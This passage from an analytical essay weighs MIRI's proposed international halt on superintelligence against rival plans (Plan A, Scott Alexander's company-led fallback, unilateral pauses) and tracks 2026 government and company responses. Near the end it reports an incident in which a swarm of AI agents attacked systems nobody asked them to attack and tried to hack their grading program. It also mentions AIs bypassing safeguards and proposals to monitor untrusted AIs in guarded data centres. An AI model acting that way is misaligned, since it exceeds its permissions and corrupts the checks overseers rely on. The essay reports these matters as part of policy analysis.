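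Watching researchers and data centres would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. But that danger arises only if someone solves alignment, which MIRI thinks unlikely. Given that view, the risk of extinction is a stronger answer, and a reader who doubts that risk has more reason to worry about the surveillance.

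### Cheating and the risk of war

States that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than twenty inspections of this kind a year. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence effort and receive everything the Technical Body learned.

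The council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on whistleblowers and its own spies. The team expects a determined intelligence service to notice any large secret project, but is less confident about small ones.

If a state builds towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate.

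One objection is that this could start a war. MIRI argues that states which understand the threat may attack each other's projects with or without a treaty, and that an agreement would give them other options to try first. Scher and colleagues add that a clear threat of force deters better than a vague one. They cite the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and US airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

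In each of those cases, a stronger country attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons, so none of them shows how China would respond to an American strike on its data centres, or how the United States would respond to a Chinese one. The promise not to retaliate also binds only members, and the states most likely to refuse the rules are those that never join. The threat of a strike could deter a small country, but whether the United States and China keep to the agreement depends much more on both wanting it to last.

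### Changing the rules and ending the halt

The Technical Body's director could tighten the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the agreement if all its members agreed, and would hold a review conference every three years. A state could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and members could use force against it afterwards. The team knows that rules on withdrawal may not work, because North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

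The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse and run a cautious joint project. They leave the details open and expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

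These conditions are reasonable but too imprecise for anyone to tell when they have been met. Researchers would also have to show that a method works on superintelligence before anyone has built it. Because the council acts only by consensus, either government could keep the restrictions in place after the other thought them unnecessary. A country that believed it had solved alignment would then have a strong reason to leave the agreement.

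### Plan A: a shorter pause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, through a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains its reasoning.

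Like MIRI's draft, Plan A starts with a deal between the two countries, joint control of new chips and a search for old ones. All chips go to data centres that both sides can audit. But the companies keep training better models there, under a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans and plan to spend roughly ten years using huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. In the scenario, the work goes faster and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

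Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer:

- Agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5% might need a little over a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage.
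- Chips and training methods keep improving, so that eventually a university's computers might be enough to train a dangerous model.
- Delay also postpones any help AI could give against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

If the estimate of hidden chips is right, it is a serious problem for MIRI, because a halt of several decades would give a cheating government enough time to build superintelligence in secret. MIRI's limits on research would slow that work, but nobody can estimate well by how much. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

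MIRI mainly objects that a plan like this depends on AIs that may not be trustworthy. Plan A does not assume that the AIs are fully aligned, so it keeps them in guarded data centres where people and other AIs monitor them. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of controlling such systems or of getting good alignment research from them, and they call relying on this an irresponsible gamble. The agreement they propose would stop development before such systems exist. The choice between the plans therefore depends mostly on whether people can safely get useful work from AIs of roughly human ability.

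Readers of the announcement argued about the same trade-off. One objected that Plan A lets researchers keep sharing ideas, so someone might publish a method efficient enough to make the data-centre rules useless. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe, but also said that Plan S, the scenario's alternative halt of more than 25 years, "might even be better than Plan A". Another reader asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments learned of such a method and each could use it in secret. That question also applies to MIRI's draft, since the Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both governments.

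### Where governments stood by December 2026

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They think even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade leaders to act. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. MIRI still thinks, as Bourgon did in 2024, that a crisis could create the political will.

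In September 2026, governments showed more concern but did not ask for a halt. Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president published on 21 September. They called for mandatory testing of models before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability. MIRI's agreement would need an institution with some of the same functions, but the one the leaders described would have no power to stop training.

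The leaders' text does not mention MIRI. It cites recent cases in which AI systems bypassed safeguards and broke into real computer systems, as well as warnings from scientists and executives. It is therefore evidence that governments have become more worried, but not that MIRI's campaign changed their minds.

At the UN General Assembly the next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, which goes further than oversight but still allows development to continue. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed such calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but wanted firmer action. He asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt work on the most dangerous abilities, especially AI that improves itself. Each country could begin this partial halt without waiting for a treaty.

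Two later initiatives were closer to oversight than to a halt. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and large AI companies backed a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", according to *Burnham* (Self, 2026). He feared AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

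Burnham wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as the Prime Minister's Office put it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to promote a "Manchester Compact". *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. Burnham's fear of self-improving AI is close to MIRI's, but a company could meet all these requirements and keep training more powerful models.

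The United States is the larger obstacle. At the UN that same week, President Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre notes. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call. Under MIRI's draft, either country's refusal is enough to prevent a halt.

MIRI does not expect the two countries to accept the whole agreement at once. Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path that begins with a joint promise not to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other essential services. The two governments would then set up secure communication channels, warn each other of large training runs and test ways of checking limits before negotiating the limits themselves. The path would build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement leaves both free to develop AI.

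## The case for continuing to influence AI companies

Lisa Thiergart, who was at MIRI, dissented from its January 2024 update. She expected more from influencing AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. She agreed that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but thought that in the longer term MIRI was best at research, and she wanted it to hire more people to run experiments.

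Thiergart was also thinking of regulators. If a law requires AI systems to pass safety tests, someone has to work out what to measure and what the results mean, and she did not want only the labs to do this. The same technical work might persuade an executive and give a government something to put into law. MIRI's Technical Governance Team took up part of this idea, but it has mostly addressed the US government rather than the labs.

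Her three years end in January 2027. In late November 2026 the head of Anthropic was still outlining what a federal law on frontier AI might contain, so her doubts about quick regulation have held up well for the United States. It is harder to judge whether the companies were easier to influence.

### How one company can influence the others

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a single company can change the industry through a "Race to the Top". A company that builds AI carefully publishes its safety methods, and competitors can copy them. Its good practices also attract skilled staff, so competitors adopt the practices to keep up. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have named a practice, he writes, the other companies almost always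 become much more interested in it.

If this works, a safety measure can spread through the industry without any new law. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that it does. But CA23, who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, also thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). CA23 adds that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

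Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that a company that leads also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence doesn't justify the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still raise other companies' standards from second place. Anthropic could therefore slow down somewhat without losing all of its influence.

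### A fallback if governments do not agree

Scott Alexander begins with the possibility that governments never agree to stop. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, still prefers a global pause, and hopes it would last for decades. He uses the term broadly enough to include both a long international halt like MIRI's and the AI Futures Project's shorter Plan A. But he also wants a fallback, which he calls Plan C:

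1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When their AIs are on the brink of superintelligence, these companies agree among themselves to pause.
3. They spend their lead on alignment research, with help from those very advanced AIs.
4. They release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, just before the other companies catch up.

A lead of two or six months would allow that many months of research. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no global pause. He says that most people in AI safety expected to need something like it until about 2023. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a global pause after ChatGPT, but that many now treat the fallback as discredited or have never heard of it.

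Decker (2026) supports him with an economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company. Companies can reduce the risk by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks dangerous, but both take money and time that only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up and take bigger risks. Decker also believes that AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, which makes it easier to accept a plan that lets the leaders continue.

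Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes SURA's three demands. Safety-minded companies should stop even if they expect their rivals to continue. Safety-minded employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. A safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries keep racing. Alexander objects that this would remove the companies and people the fallback needs, while adding little or nothing to the chance of a global pause.

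Some invented numbers show what has to be true for him to be right. Suppose that a global pause has a 5% chance of happening and would remove all the danger, and that unilateral stops would ruin the fallback completely. If the fallback would otherwise work 30% of the time, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

5% + (95% × 30%) = 33.5%

Stopping alone would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a global pause from 5% to more than 33.5%. If the fallback had only a 2% chance of working, raising the chance of a pause to about 7% would be enough. So Alexander's argument is strong only for someone who thinks a few months of hurried research could well succeed.

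### How far this applies to MIRI

MIRI's central demand is a worldwide halt that governments enforce, and Alexander supports that too. In *Open Thread 427*, earlier in 2026, he complained that critics of a pause kept wrongly assuming it would have to be unilateral. MIRI's governance team shares some of his doubts about a unilateral pause, since it expects China would soon catch up if only the United States stopped.

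MIRI's staff have expressed mixed views about working at the companies. Rob Bensinger has criticised effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most useful ways of doing good, for supplying early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies. But he also doubted that such criticism would make anyone at Anthropic stop working, and MIRI has counted the companies' safety teams among its allies. These statements fall well short of telling every employee to quit, although criticism like Bensinger's might still discourage people from joining.

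MIRI and Alexander disagree more clearly about the fallback. MIRI's leaders do not expect a few months of research to make superintelligence safe, so they would see little loss in ruining the fallback. Alexander thinks that would take away a large part of humanity's chances.

### Do the efforts conflict?

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world as a whole should therefore work on both plans, but does not think it follows that each person or group must. He also thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. He thinks extreme unilateral stops might harm the fallback and expects more reasonable ones to help it slightly, if anything, though he is unsure.

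This answer suits MIRI's public campaign quite well. MIRI can concentrate on governments while others work on the companies, and a worried public may make executives more careful. The answer is less convincing about resignations, because a company that loses its alignment researchers has fewer people to do the research the fallback depends on.

Mowshowitz replies that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. In one recent case, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay about the AI safety community. Amodei publicly called for slower progress the same month, but he gave other reasons, so the timing alone does not show that Coxon's departure changed anything at the company.

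### A pause that can end

Alexander's argument is strongest against a company that stops for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a more limited pause. A company announces that it has stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It keeps the affected staff by moving them to alignment work and its existing products. If other companies do not follow, it starts training again.

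Irving also questions whether companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others pause too. To keep such a promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped and how they would respond. Companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that goes first can define the pause around its own teams and projects, and work out a common definition with others later.

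The limited pause answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its people and can return to the race. But the company still loses time. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a trial pause of that length could use up a company's whole lead. Rivals might also wait if they know the company will resume when nobody follows.

Alexander's case for protecting the fallback needs a larger lead than Anthropic may ever have. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month when the time comes to use it for alignment research. If that is right, Anthropic could lose first place through even a short trial pause, but the fallback would have allowed only a few weeks of research anyway.

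### Whether the fallback is just racing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that the fallback is equivalent to openly nationalist plans to win the AI race. In both, a group decides that powerful AI is dangerous, sees itself as the good side, and concludes that it must build the AI first. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Racing fails this test because every competitor can use the same reasoning to justify going faster.

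In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander repeats that he would first seek a pause that includes governments, and then one among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange it, but he does not think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. Likewise, he would not ask Ukraine to stop defending itself because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

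Ben Pace answers with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a second army to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second army or arrest its members too.

The main difference between the cases is that Ukraine can win a war and survive, while a careful company that builds a misaligned superintelligence destroys itself along with everyone else. Alexander's comparisons are therefore fair only if careful companies have a much better chance of solving alignment than careless ones. Even if they do, Buterin's objection still applies, because a company that intends to win gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which may leave everyone less time to solve alignment.

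### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic said in June that developers needed a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also repeated its argument that slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

On 28 July, employees of several companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development.

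Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By September the letter had 1,386 signatures. OpenAI published a supportive statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which said that the world might at some point need to pace AI and that the company hoped to contribute to US-led work on the tools for doing so.

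The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, without asking any company to slow down now. This ability is close to the off switch that MIRI proposed as a second-best aim in 2024. One signatory, commenting on an early version of *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within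 six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second might need government support, because the law makes some forms of coordination between companies difficult.

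Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when MIRI began calling for a halt. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act independently, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from present models, and he believes another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI's leaders would also welcome more time, but they do not expect a year or two of research by unenhanced humans to be enough.

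His November essay turns the proposal into an outline for US legislation with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
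- The government could block the training or release of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever thought otherwise.

This gives Thiergart some support. Amodei's description of the swarm incident drew on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. She wanted to put roughly this kind of outside technical evidence before lab decision makers. But the incident and the speed of progress probably persuaded him more than any campaign did. Executives and employees also responded largely by asking governments to act, so influencing companies may be most useful as another way to influence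 governments.

Agreement on pacing may also be shallower than it looks. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. Defending a particular rule for pacing the frontier is much harder than saying one wants to pace it.

### The delayed training run

Anthropic also acted on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted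 the decision.

Anthropic has therefore shown that it will sometimes accept a delay without a binding commitment to pause, having dropped its own in February. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's abilities to alignment and safety. The delay is still much more limited than the pause Irving describes, because research on making AI more capable continues.

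That is probably why it gains so little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait before new models assist AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
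| 60–90-day wait before new models assist AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |

By this estimate, Anthropic gains one day for every two to three weeks it delays training. The two-week figure assumes Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait, which it has adopted as an experiment, throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The estimate for the longer wait assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the figures for the waits are very uncertain, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay. Even if the estimate were several times too low, the gain would be only a couple of weeks.

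The AI Futures Project welcomes most of Amodei's legislation but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, while the two governments negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. His plan is much like Irving's limited pause applied to a country, and its fallback is the kind that Alexander wants to preserve.

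### MIRI's response

MIRI appears not to have answered the letter or Amodei's essays directly. Its public message changed little after the letter and the first essay. It launched its *Do not accept* campaign in November, before the second essay. In a statement at the launch, quoted by rcc, Bourgon said that AI companies were "racing to build superintelligence" and that the public had never agreed to the risks.

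This is consistent with MIRI's earlier position. *The Problem* says that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert catastrophe. A waiting period of two or three months would hardly qualify. But the letter is an opportunity for MIRI. Many people who build frontier AI have now asked for tools to slow it down, and an international halt would need some of the same tools. MIRI's governance team has spent more than two years working on them.
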